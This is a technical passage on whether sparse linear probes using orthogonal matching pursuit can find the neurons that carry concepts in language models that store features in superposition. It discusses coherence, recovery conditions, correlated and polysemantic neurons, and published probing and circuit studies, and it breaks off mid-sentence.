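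Random directions work nearly as well. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero, the cosine between two rows is typically about $1/\sqrt m$, so adding features makes the neurons less correlated. With 16,384 neurons and ten times as many features, the largest of the 134 million pairwise correlations would be about 0.014, so the coherence condition would hold for $k$ up to about 35.

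ReLU neurons can't quite reach the ideal. Suppose that feature strengths are never negative, that a neuron's activation is zero when no feature is active, and that every feature sometimes occurs alone. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no entry of $W$ can be negative. Two rows without negative entries are perpendicular only if no feature appears in both. If all the neurons were uncorrelated, each feature would therefore affect just one neuron. With more features than neurons, two features would have to point in the same direction, and nothing could tell them apart. ReLU neurons that keep every feature distinguishable must therefore be slightly correlated. (Many recent models use activation functions with some negative outputs, to which this argument doesn't apply.)

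### Neurons that share features

How large must those correlations be? Suppose two neurons each carry $r$ independent features with equal variance and equal positive weights, and they have $q$ of these features in common. Each neuron's variance is proportional to $r$ and their covariance to $q$, so their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{q}{r}$$

For $k = 3$, the coherence condition requires $q/r < 1/5$, so two neurons that carry 20 features each can share at most three of them. A shared feature with opposite signs in the two neurons subtracts from their covariance instead of adding to it.

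This still leaves a lot of room for superposition. For example, if 163,840 features are each placed on ten neurons chosen at random from 16,384, each neuron carries about 100 features. Most pairs of neurons share no features, and the pair with the most overlap shares four or five. The coherence is then about 0.05, which satisfies the condition up to about $k = 10$. Arranging the features so that no two neurons share more than one would lower the coherence to 0.01.

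Trained networks may share features less evenly than this. Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated word sequences, and argued from the model's weights that the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. That suggests a large $r$ in those layers, but the correlation also depends on $q$, which nobody can count without knowing the features.

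The exact recovery condition is more forgiving than coherence. Suppose the $k$ neurons in the support carry $r$ features each and have none in common with each other. A decoy carries $s$ features, of which $t$ also appear somewhere in the support. With all weights equal, the decoy's regression coefficients sum to

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{rs}}$$

If the decoy carries as many features as each true neuron, the sum is $t/r$, which is below 1 unless every one of the decoy's features also appears in the support. A decoy with fewer features than the true neurons can't reach 1. A decoy can break the condition only if it has more features than the true neurons and shares much of its content with several of them. The polysemantic neuron that tracked $a + b + c$ in the earlier example of search error does both. It has $r = 1$, $s = 3$ and $t = 2$, so its sum is 1.15.

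### An example with four features and three neurons

The example below is a small layer in superposition in which OMP goes wrong. The features $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are independent and have unit variance, and the three neurons are

$$x_1 = A + \tfrac12 D, \qquad x_2 = B - \tfrac12 D, \qquad x_3 = A + B + C$$

The concept to predict is $y = A + B$. The first two neurons sum to $y$ exactly because their contributions from $D$ cancel, so $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is the right support in every sense the theorems use.

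The third neuron contains both parts of the concept, and its correlation with $y$ is $2/\sqrt6 = 0.82$, compared with $1/\sqrt{2.5} = 0.63$ for each of the other two. OMP therefore picks $x_3$ first. In the second round $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie, and adding either one explains 73% of the variance in $y$, whereas the right pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, explains 100%. As in the earlier three-neuron example, OMP would need a third round to select both.

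The exact recovery condition does not hold in this failure case. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $-0.2$, and $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.52 with each. Regressing the standardised $x_3$ on the other two gives coefficients of $0.52/(1 - 0.2) = 0.65$, which sum to 1.29, while the condition requires a sum below 1.

More polysemanticity would have helped here. If $x_3$ carried four unrelated features instead of only $C$, its correlation with the concept would drop to 0.58, the sum of its coefficients would drop to 0.91, and OMP would find the right pair. The risk that a neuron misleads OMP therefore depends on how much of its variance comes from the parts of one concept, and the number of features it carries is a poor guide to that risk.

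### Frequent features and correlated features

The tight-frame result assumed that all features have the same variance, but features that occur at different rates have different variances. A feature that is active with probability $p$ and strength 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, so one that occurs on 10% of inputs has about nine times the variance of one that occurs on 1%. In the example of three arrows at 120 degrees, the two neurons are uncorrelated when the variances are equal. If the second feature occurs on 10% of inputs and the other two on 1%, the correlation between the neurons becomes $-0.68$ with the same $W$.

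In a large layer, the worry is a frequent feature that affects many neurons at once. If one common feature accounts for a share $s$ of every neuron's variance and the neurons are otherwise unrelated, every pair has a correlation of $s$ in absolute value. The coherence condition for $k = 5$ then fails once $s$ reaches 11%. But the coefficients in the exact recovery condition sum to

$$\frac{ks}{1+(k-1)s}$$

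which is below 1 for any $s$ below 1. Without noise, OMP would find the support even if the common feature made up half of every neuron's variance. The cost appears when there is noise: at $s = 1/2$ and $k = 5$, the minimum weight that the theorems require is 12 times what it would be for uncorrelated neurons.

An unevenly shared feature can make OMP select a wrong neuron even without noise. Suppose ten true neurons each get 5% of their variance from the common feature, while a decoy gets 50%. If the concept is the sum of the ten standardised true neurons, each of them scores 1.45 in the first round and the decoy scores 1.58. The decoy scores higher because the common feature's ten small contributions add up in the concept, and the decoy matches their total better than any single true neuron does.

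Correlations between features have a similar tendency to accumulate. Let two neurons each carry ten features with equal positive weights, sharing none, and let every pair of features have a correlation of 0.05. The correlation between the neurons is

$$\frac{r^2 c}{r + r(r-1)c} = \frac{100 \times 0.05}{10 + 90 \times 0.05} = 0.34$$

where $c$ is the correlation between features. With one feature per neuron it would be 0.05, and with 100 it would be 0.84. Weights of mixed sign would cancel most of this. So polysemanticity can make weak correlations between features matter, provided that the features push their neurons in the same direction.

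Features of real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Each word is a feature, so the features are known, and a few directions account for much of their covariance. Autoencoders with a narrow hidden layer, or with a training penalty on large weights, placed words that occur together in similar directions rather than spreading them apart, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The tidy polygons of earlier toy models, which came mostly from independent features, may therefore not be a good guide to language models.

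Even when a few directions dominate the feature covariance, the correlation between neurons also depends on how the neurons line up with those directions. Suppose the activations vary along two perpendicular directions, with variances of 9 and 1. Two neurons that lie along these directions are uncorrelated, but two neurons at 45 degrees to them have a correlation of 0.8.

### Activations that are not centred

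If a researcher skips the centring step, OMP compares columns by their cosines, and two neurons with positive means have a positive cosine even if they are independent. Their means act like a shared feature that is active on every input. Two independent ReLU neurons with mean-zero Gaussian inputs have a cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, which only just satisfies the coherence condition for $k = 2$ and fails it for $k = 3$. The cosine is smaller for neurons that rarely fire. If two independent neurons output 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 otherwise, their cosine is $p$.

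Some coordinates of language models have especially large offsets. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for *outlier dimensions*, whose activations are extreme on at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand dimensions, in the last layer of each of eight models. Outlier dimensions are coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here. In most of the models, the activations of some outlier dimensions rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. Centring removes a constant offset but not this shared variation.

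Centring doesn't help with rare extreme values either. Macocco and colleagues distinguish outlier dimensions from *massive activations*, which occur only on particular tokens and can be 1,000 times the mean. Suppose two columns of 5,000 entries are independent with unit variance, except that both take the value 100 on one input. Their correlation is 0.67. A value of 1,000 would raise it to 0.995.

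### Chance correlations in a finite sample

Everything so far concerns true correlations, but a probe works with a sample. Estimating a correlation from $n$ inputs gives an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and a layer has so many pairs that the largest error is several times that. For $d$ independent and roughly Gaussian neurons, the largest sample correlation is slightly below

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}$$

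With 5,000 inputs and 16,384 neurons, this formula gives 0.088, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.083. The guarantee requires coherence below 0.091 for $k = 6$ and below 0.077 for $k = 7$. So even if no two neurons were truly correlated, mutual coherence could certify supports of size six at most. Certifying supports of size ten would take about 12,000 inputs, and more if the inputs are neighbouring tokens from the same text, since those are not independent.

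With fewer inputs than neurons, the columns of $X$ can't all be perpendicular, for the same geometric reason that the columns of $W$ can't be when features outnumber neurons. This forced overlap is only 0.012 here, and nearly all of the 0.083 comes from chance.

The problem is worse for neurons that rarely fire. If 1,000 independent neurons each output 1 on five of 5,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, then in about four of their half a million pairs, both neurons will fire on the same two inputs by chance. Each of those pairs has a sample correlation of 0.4, which rules out a coherence guarantee even for $k = 2$.

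These are limits on what coherence can certify. By the average-case theorem for Gaussian matrices, OMP itself may need far fewer inputs.

### What the nonlinearity changes

The identity $WCW^\top$ leaves out the layer's nonlinearity, so it describes neurons only approximately. For two zero-mean Gaussian sums with equal variance, a ReLU changes a correlation of 0.5 to 0.43 and one of $-0.5$ to $-0.31$, and leaves a correlation of zero unchanged. Sums over many independent features may be close to Gaussian, but sums over a few sparse features aren't, and then even uncorrelated sums can produce correlated neurons.

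In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured the covariance before and after the nonlinearity. A few directions held most of the variance before the nonlinearity, and the variance was spread more evenly after it. With the common optimiser AdamW, this spreading was large in the early layers, while with the newer Muon it was small throughout. In GPT-2 models trained without normalisation layers, GELU neurons in the early layers showed almost no spreading.

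The inherited structure survives the nonlinearity, though. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) proves that if the variances along successive directions fall off as a power law, they still do so after a random projection and a polynomial activation function, and it finds the same for ReLU in simulations. In three image networks trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the fall-off was at least slightly steeper in the last layer than in the images. So the weights and feature statistics suggest what correlations to expect, but one has to measure the actual correlations on the activations after the nonlinearity.

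### What researchers have measured

The most direct measurement comes from *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), which computed the correlation between every pair of neurons within a layer, just after the nonlinearity, on prompts from a set of yes/no questions. The experiments covered the first, middle and last blocks of each model. At full precision, Llama-2-7B had 21,644 pairs with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8, and Phi-2, a smaller model, had 907,352.

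The mutual coherence of at least one layer in each model was therefore 0.8 or more on these prompts. That is far above the limit for $k = 2$, so in those layers the coherence condition gives no guarantee for probes with more than one neuron.

This is less damaging than it sounds. A Llama-2-7B layer has 11,008 neurons, which form about 61 million pairs, so highly correlated pairs are rare. The 21,644 pairs could all come from one cluster of 209 near-duplicate neurons, or they could involve most of the neurons. In Phi-2, many of the pairs may involve neurons that hardly respond to anything, because correlation ignores scale and the activations of 21.5% of the neurons in its first layer never left the range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. Standardising the columns for a probe also magnifies the activations of such neurons. The prompts shared a fixed instruction, so the correlations may be different on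 more varied text.

An isolated near-duplicate doesn't violate the exact recovery condition. With noise, though, a decoy that has a correlation of 0.8 with one true neuron and none with the others multiplies the required minimum weight by five. If OMP picks the near-duplicate, the probe will predict almost as well but use the wrong neuron.

Moderate correlations spread over many neurons are a more serious threat, because they add up across the support. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a mean correlation of about 0.24 between feed-forward neurons selective for the same semantic role, such as who performed an action, and 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. The first figure exceeds the coherence limit for $k = 3$, even though it is an average and the limit applies to the largest correlation. But these neurons were chosen for their selectivity,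 so they may not be typical of their layers.

Evidence about whole layers comes from the spread of their variance. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained LLaMA-style models of 70 to 250 million parameters and computed the *participation ratio* of the neurons' covariance matrix. With eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

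which equals $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when a single direction holds all of it. In the 250-million-parameter model with 2,048 neurons per layer, it was 26. Across all the sizes and widths they tried, it ranged from 10 to 80, even though the widest layers had more than 6,000 neurons.

One can translate this into correlations. If all neurons have equal variance, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is proportional to the sum of all squared correlations, which gives

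$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}}$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared correlation between different neurons. A participation ratio of 26 among 2,048 neurons corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.19. Over the whole range from 10 to 80, the typical correlation is between 0.32 and 0.11.

These figures are upper limits on the typical correlation when each pair is weighted by the neurons' variances. A low participation ratio can come from correlated neurons, or from a few uncorrelated neurons with very large variance, whose effect standardising would remove. The participation ratio can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on the eigenvalues, not on how the neurons line up with the eigenvectors.

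If the typical correlation were 0.19, whether the exact recovery condition held would depend on the pattern of correlations. It would still hold if they came from one evenly shared feature, as shown above, but not if they had no pattern. In that case, roughly a fifth of all decoys would have coefficients summing to more than 1 for a support of five neurons, and even at $k = 3$ there would be a few such decoys for a typical support. OMP might still succeed for many concepts, but its success would not be guaranteed.

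### Redundancy within and across layers

Researchers have also looked for redundancy between units more directly, usually by grouping them. In an early example, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) clustered the coordinates within each of two language models, BERT and XLNet, by their correlations over about 44,000 words. They kept one random coordinate from each cluster and trained classifiers on those. They could discard 85% of BERT's coordinates and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

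This result is weaker evidence about sparse probes than it appears from the percentages. The coordinates were layer outputs, not activations just after a nonlinearity. The clustering threshold also allowed correlations as low as about 0.3 within a cluster, so Dalvi and colleagues removed more than near-copies. And some of the redundancy was between neighbouring layers, which doesn't affect a probe that selects from one layer at a time.

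In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, and found a different kind of redundancy. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, but removing several starts to disrupt the prediction, which Shilov and colleagues describe as redundant voting.

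A probe confined to one layer would include only one of these six neurons, so their redundancy doesn't increase that layer's coherence. If a researcher pooled neurons from several layers into one design matrix, the six might well be correlated, and a greedy probe could stop after selecting one or two of them because the rest would add little. This is a guess, because the study measured the effect of removing neurons, not their correlation. It also found 17 "always on" neurons, each among the five most influential in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. These would be good places to look for a widely shared feature.

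Nobody appears to have published the mutual coherence of a layer of neurons, or its restricted eigenvalues, which measure how close any $k$ neurons come to being linearly dependent. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) computes pairwise correlations for neurons that affect rare tokens, but uses them to form clusters. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses coherence to bound the restricted isometry constant of a learned dictionary of directions, not of neurons. Restricted eigenvalues are as hard to compute as restricted isometry constants, but coherence is easy to compute. The correlation matrix for a layer of 16,384 neurons takes up about one gigabyte.

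## Does a concept stored in superposition have a small set of neurons to find?

The theorems about OMP assume that exactly $k$ neurons have nonzero weights. A layer in superposition can violate this assumption completely even when its neurons are uncorrelated, which is the ideal case for the design conditions.

### The best linear readout of a feature

Take the tight-frame layer again, with $m$ independent features of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and directions of length one, and leave out the nonlinearity. The least-squares weights for predicting the strength of feature $i$ from all $d$ neurons are

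$$\beta = \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, f_i) = \Big(\sigma^2 \tfrac{m}{d} I\Big)^{-1} \sigma^2 w_i = \tfrac{d}{m}\, w_i$$

The best readout weights each neuron in proportion to its entry in the feature's direction. If that direction is spread over every neuron in the layer, the readout also uses every neuron, so orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) has no smaller set of neurons to recover.

This readout explains a fraction $d/m$ of the feature's variance. A readout that uses only the neurons in a set $S$ explains

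$$R^2_S = \frac{d}{m} \sum_{a \in S} w_{ai}^2$$

so $k$ neurons capture only their share of the squared direction.

The $d/m$ limit holds more generally as an average. If the features are independent, the fractions of variance explained by the best linear readouts of all $m$ features add up to at most $d$ for any $W$. Let $C$ be the diagonal matrix of feature variances. The fraction for feature $i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $C^{1/2}W^\top(WCW^\top)^{-1}WC^{1/2}$. This matrix is a projection onto a $d$-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries sum to the dimension of that space. One feature can therefore exceed $d/m$ only if others fall below it. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and a linear readout explains at most half the variance of each. A readout with a ReLU can explain nearly all of it when the features are sparse.

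### An example with 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Let $d = 512$ and $m = 4{,}096$, and let each feature be active on one input in a thousand ($p = 0.001$), always with strength 1. About four features are then active on a typical input. The best linear readout of any feature explains only 1/8 of its variance.

A probe only has to tell whether the feature is present, though, and for that the same readout is excellent. Taking the inner product of the activations with the feature's direction gives

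$$w_i^\top x = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j$$

When the feature is present, the first term goes up by 1. The second term is interference from other features, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(m/d - 1)\,p(1-p)}$, or 0.084. The two cases are therefore about 12 standard deviations apart. (Random directions, which overlap slightly more than a tight frame, would give about 11.)

Both numbers are right because the feature is rare. Its variance is 0.001 and the interference has a variance of 0.007, so the feature accounts for one eighth of the readout's variance. In a probing dataset where half the inputs contain the concept, the feature's variance would be 0.25 and the same readout would explain 97% of it.

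If a set of neurons holds a share $s$ of the squared direction, the separation in standard deviations is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{s}{(m/d - s)\,p(1-p)}}$$

The table shows this for a flat direction, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{512}$. The accuracies are calculated by treating the interference as Gaussian and putting the threshold halfway between the two cases.

| Neurons used | Share of squared direction | Variance explained at $p = 0.001$ | Separation | Accuracy on balanced classes |
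|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.24% | 1.6 | 78% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.2% | 3.5 | 96% |
| 100 | 20% | 2.4% | 5.0 | 99% |
| 512 | 100% | 12.5% | 12.0 | nearly 100% |

All of the roughly $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets of ten neurons predict equally well. In a finite sample, chance correlations would determine which set the probe selects, so a probe trained on new data would probably select a different ten. No theorem could guarantee that OMP finds the right set here, because no set is better than the others.

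A flat direction is an extreme case, so suppose instead that the entries of the direction are random Gaussian numbers. The ten largest entries then account for about 14% of its squared length, and a probe on those ten neurons has a separation of 4.2 and an accuracy of about 98%. A probe on the next ten neurons would be about 96% accurate, and the remaining 492 account for most of the squared length. A ten-neuron probe can therefore be 98% accurate even though the feature has no special relationship with any neuron, so high accuracy at small $k$ is weak evidence that the direction has only a few nonzero entries.

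If the direction had only ten nonzero entries, ten neurons would reach the full separation of 12, and adding more would not help. So to judge whether a concept has a small set of neurons, we can check whether performance stops improving as $k$ grows.

A sparse probe needs each feature to involve few neurons. Superposition relies on a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are active on each input, and researchers have some evidence for that. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) found that sparse sums of learned directions described the activations of several small language models much better than they described control data. This doesn't show that each feature involves few neurons. In the example above, four features are active at a time and each involves all 512 neurons.

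### Neurons that carry a feature and neurons that decode it

In a tight frame, the neurons that carry a feature are also the ones that the best readout uses. This stops being true when neurons are correlated. For independent features, the best readout is then

$$\beta \propto \mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1} w_i$$

The entries of $w_i$ are *encoding weights*, which describe how the feature affects each neuron. The entries of $\beta$ are *decoding weights*, which describe how to combine neurons to estimate the feature. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can give a large decoding weight to a neuron that the feature doesn't affect, because that neuron helps cancel interference.

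Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. Only the first channel's average differs between the two experimental conditions, and the noise in the two channels has a correlation of about $-0.77$. The optimal linear classifier puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Part of the second channel's large weight comes from its smaller scale, but on standardised channels it would still be about 0.4 times the first channel's weight.

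Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*, and the neuron that tracked only $f_2$ in the earlier example of identification error was one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common methods for explaining machine-learning models also assign importance to suppressors, so the problem isn't limited to reading weights directly.

The number of neurons that carry a feature can differ greatly from the number needed to decode it. Suppose one neuron tracks $f + g_1 + \dots + g_{20}$, twenty others each track one of the $g$'s, and all these features are independent with equal variance. Only one neuron carries $f$, but an exact readout needs all 21, and the best ten-neuron probe explains just 8% of the variance of $f$. Conversely, if one neuron tracks $f$ alone and 99 others each track $f$ plus a different unrelated feature, then 100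 neurons carry $f$ but one is enough to decode it.

In the OMP theorems, the support is the set of neurons with nonzero decoding weights. These may not be the neurons that carry the concept, so even exact recovery of the support can select the wrong neurons. The two sets are guaranteed to match when neurons are uncorrelated, but Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever the case in real neuroimaging data. The measurements in the previous section suggest that neurons in language models are often correlated too.

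Reversing the formula converts decoding weights into encoding weights. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single readout $\hat y = \beta^\top x$, the encoding weights are proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\beta$, the covariance of each neuron with the readout's output. In the two-channel example, this correctly gives the second channel a weight of zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms this analytically for a similar two-variable model.

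Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The decoding weights of a logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true encoding pattern. Adding the Lasso's sparsity penalty raised this only to 0.65. After conversion, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every classifier they tried. So a classifier's weights can be sparse and still be a poor guide to which channels carry the signal.

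The conversion is only as good as the readout, so a ten-neuron probe with a lot of interference in its output will attribute some of that interference to the concept. The conversion also can't separate features that occur together. If "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear in the same passages, a neuron that responds only to "December" will get a nonzero encoding weight for "Christmas".

### How many neurons concepts used in the Pythia models

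In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from Pythia, a family of language models, to see whether real directions are flat or concentrated. They found concepts that needed anywhere from one neuron to around a thousand.

At the sparse end, single neurons fired almost only on French text or on Go code. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, setting the French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

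The clearest case of a small set of neurons in superposition involved compound words such as "social security". For each of 21 compounds, Gurnee and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 passages ending in the compound and 8,000 ending in one of its two words paired with a different word. Many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but they were the early-layer neurons described above, which also respond to unrelated word sequences.

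Combining neurons solved this problem. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but the other sequences that activated each one were mostly different, so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Word sequences suit this arrangement because only one can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere by being active together.

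Three neurons were enough, but they may not be the only three that work, or all the neurons involved. One to five neurons usually stood out for each compound, but the fiftieth-best neuron still classified well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network may use many more neurons than a classifier needs, because later layers benefit from a wide margin between the real feature and interference. If so, a probe that stops adding neurons once its accuracy is high will tend to underestimate how many neurons represent the concept.

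They also compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They made the mixtures by multiplying the activations by a random matrix, then compared the 50 best single mixtures with the 50 best neurons. The neurons predicted the compounds better. If feature directions were random relative to the neurons, the mixtures would have done about equally well, so this is good evidence that the directions are more concentrated in particular neurons than random ones would be. The test doesn't measure how much of each direction lies outside the top few neurons.

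The test loss of the compound-word probes is more informative about that. It fell steadily as $k$ increased, up to a kink beyond which more neurons did not help. Gurnee and colleagues think the kink plausibly shows how many neurons the model uses. With a flat direction, the loss should keep falling until the probe uses most of the layer. But a probe can also stop improving because it has too little training data or the task is too easy, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that telling a compound apart from its two separate words is easy.

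The kink was one finding in a larger survey that compared models using probes for over 100 concepts, with $k$ ranging from 256 down to 1. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and for facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number at every model size, and for some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest.

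Probes on eight randomly chosen neurons did surprisingly well, with an average F1 of 0.755, compared with about 0.9 for neurons chosen by the selection methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). The random score may overstate how well arbitrary neurons do, because the researchers kept only the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest difference in class means before training any probe. Still, the result fits the calculation above, in which almost any ten neurons predict a spread-out feature to some extent.

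The distinction between true and false statements was at the dense end. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find a few neurons that detected falsehoods, but sparse probes performed poorly. Accuracy kept rising until about $k = 1{,}024$, where it reached 90% in the best layer. If the preliminary filter applied here too, the probe had only 1,024 neurons to choose from, and accuracy might have continued to rise with more. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. In either case, OMP would return five neurons if asked for the best five, but there is no reason to think that they would be *the* falsehood neurons.

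### Superposition and composition

If no single neuron predicts a concept well but five together do, the model may store the concept in superposition across those five. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the concept might instead be composed of several simpler features, each with its own neuron.

For example, they found separate neurons for different sports, including baseball and basketball, so a probe for "athlete" would need several neurons even if none were polysemantic. You can tell this case from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. If the concept is a union of simpler ones, a given athlete activates only the neuron for their own sport, whereas in superposition all the neurons that share a feature respond to it.

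That check fails when the concept is an intersection. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. All three would fire on every positive example, and a probe would have low accuracy with one neuron but high accuracy with all three. The same would be true if the concept were in superposition.

OMP's linear model can fit a union of features exactly, but not an intersection. If five neurons each output 1 for a different sport and 0 otherwise, and each athlete plays exactly one of those sports, the sum of the neurons equals the "athlete" label and the model holds with $k = 5$. For the intersection of three independent neurons that each output 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the best linear combination explains only 3/7 of the variance in the label, although a threshold on their sum classifies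 every input correctly.

In both cases there is a small set of neurons to find, but the neurons don't each represent the concept, and they may not represent its obvious components either. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else activated the athlete neurons and found that most responded to anything about a particular sport, while the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Larger models can make a concept less sparse in this way. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters. A larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online posts that use capitals for emphasis. A probe for capital letters would then need all of them.

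### Sparse circuits

The strongest recent evidence that small sets of neurons matter comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Arora and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, and found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of units from *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). SAEs are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Many researchers had used them to find circuits because they assumed that neurons were too entangled.

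Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. A neuron's contribution was the change in its activation when the subject switched between singular and plural, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the verb scores depended on that neuron.

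They took the top $k$ neurons from this ranking and tested them in two ways:

- *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference that remains when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation. It should be close to 1.
- *Completeness* is the share that remains when the neurons inside the circuit are fixed at their averages instead. It should be close to 0.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, or about six per layer, achieved nearly perfect scores on both. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. If the distinction between singular and plural were spread evenly over the 14,336 neurons in each layer, so few neurons could not have accounted for the effect.

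Two choices made the circuits this small. One was using neurons in the strict sense, since circuits built from the coordinates of the same blocks' outputs were about 100 times larger. The other was a better method of ranking neurons. With the usual method, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from SAEs. Arora and colleagues describe their selection as greedy, but unlike OMP it ranks the neurons only once, so a better search might find an even smaller circuit.

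This result is about the neurons the model uses for one behaviour, which can be very different from the neurons that carry information about a concept. The sentences follow fixed templates in which almost nothing changes except whether a noun is singular or plural, so the circuit needs only the neurons whose response to that change affects the verb. Other neurons may carry the same information without affecting the verb, and a probe for "plural subject" could use them and be highly accurate. The low completeness score rules out a large set of backup neurons for this behaviour, but not a large set that merely correlates with the concept.

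The neurons in the circuit also don't all look like detectors of grammatical number. The neuron with the highest score at the subject has an automatically generated description that mentions the Portuguese word "podem". Arora and colleagues inspected its activations by hand and found that it responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to some plural verbs in Spanish and Portuguese. Another neuron's description is about production processes in the chemical industry. These mismatches may arise because such descriptions are often unreliable, but polysemantic neurons would also produce them. A small circuit can therefore include neurons that do many other things.

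A second experiment comes closer to individual concepts. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They fell into six groups, including one of two neurons for Texas and one of four for saying the name of a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

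Across 50 questions of this kind, rescaling a single neuron in the capital group was usually enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. That step of the computation does seem to have a very small set of neurons to find, but Arora and colleagues identified it by its effect on the answer, which a sparse probe does not measure.

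## Is the concept's signal strong enough, and does the rest behave like noise?

A greedy probe can fail to find a concept's neurons even when the set is small. The theorems about OMP also assume that each neuron in the set makes a clear contribution of its own, and that whatever the set leaves unexplained behaves like noise. Superposition makes both assumptions less plausible. When a neuron carries many features, each accounts for only a small share of the neuron's variance, and the other features make up most of the "noise".

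### A safe first pick

Suppose the concept is a single feature that is independent of all the others. If a neuron doesn't carry this feature, its activation depends only on the other features, so it has zero correlation with the label. With unlimited data, the first neuron OMP picks must therefore carry the concept, as long as at least one neuron correlates with it. This holds without low coherence or a sparse support, and regardless of the layer's nonlinearity.

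A moderate amount of data is enough to distinguish the concept's signal from noise. With 16,384 roughly Gaussian neurons and 1,000 inputs, the largest chance correlation with the label would be about 0.14. If the concept accounts for one sixteenth of a neuron's variance, that neuron's correlation with the label is 0.25, give or take 0.03, so OMP would still almost always start with a neuron that carries the concept.

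Later picks are not safe in this way. Suppose the concept is $f_1$, and one neuron tracks $f_1 + f_2$, a second tracks $f_1 + f_3$, and a third tracks only $f_2$. The first two tie in the first round. If OMP picks the $f_1 + f_2$ neuron, the residual is $(f_1 - f_2)/2$. The $f_2$ neuron then scores 0.5 and the $f_1 + f_3$ neuron scores 0.35, so OMP adds the $f_2$ neuron even though it doesn't track the concept.

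### Dilution

Even the first pick can go wrong if the concept is correlated with other features. A neuron that carries $r$ independent features with equal variance and equal weights has a correlation of $1/\sqrt r$ with each of them. Now take a decoy that carries one different feature and nothing else, and let $c$ be the correlation between that feature and the concept. The decoy scores higher in the first round when

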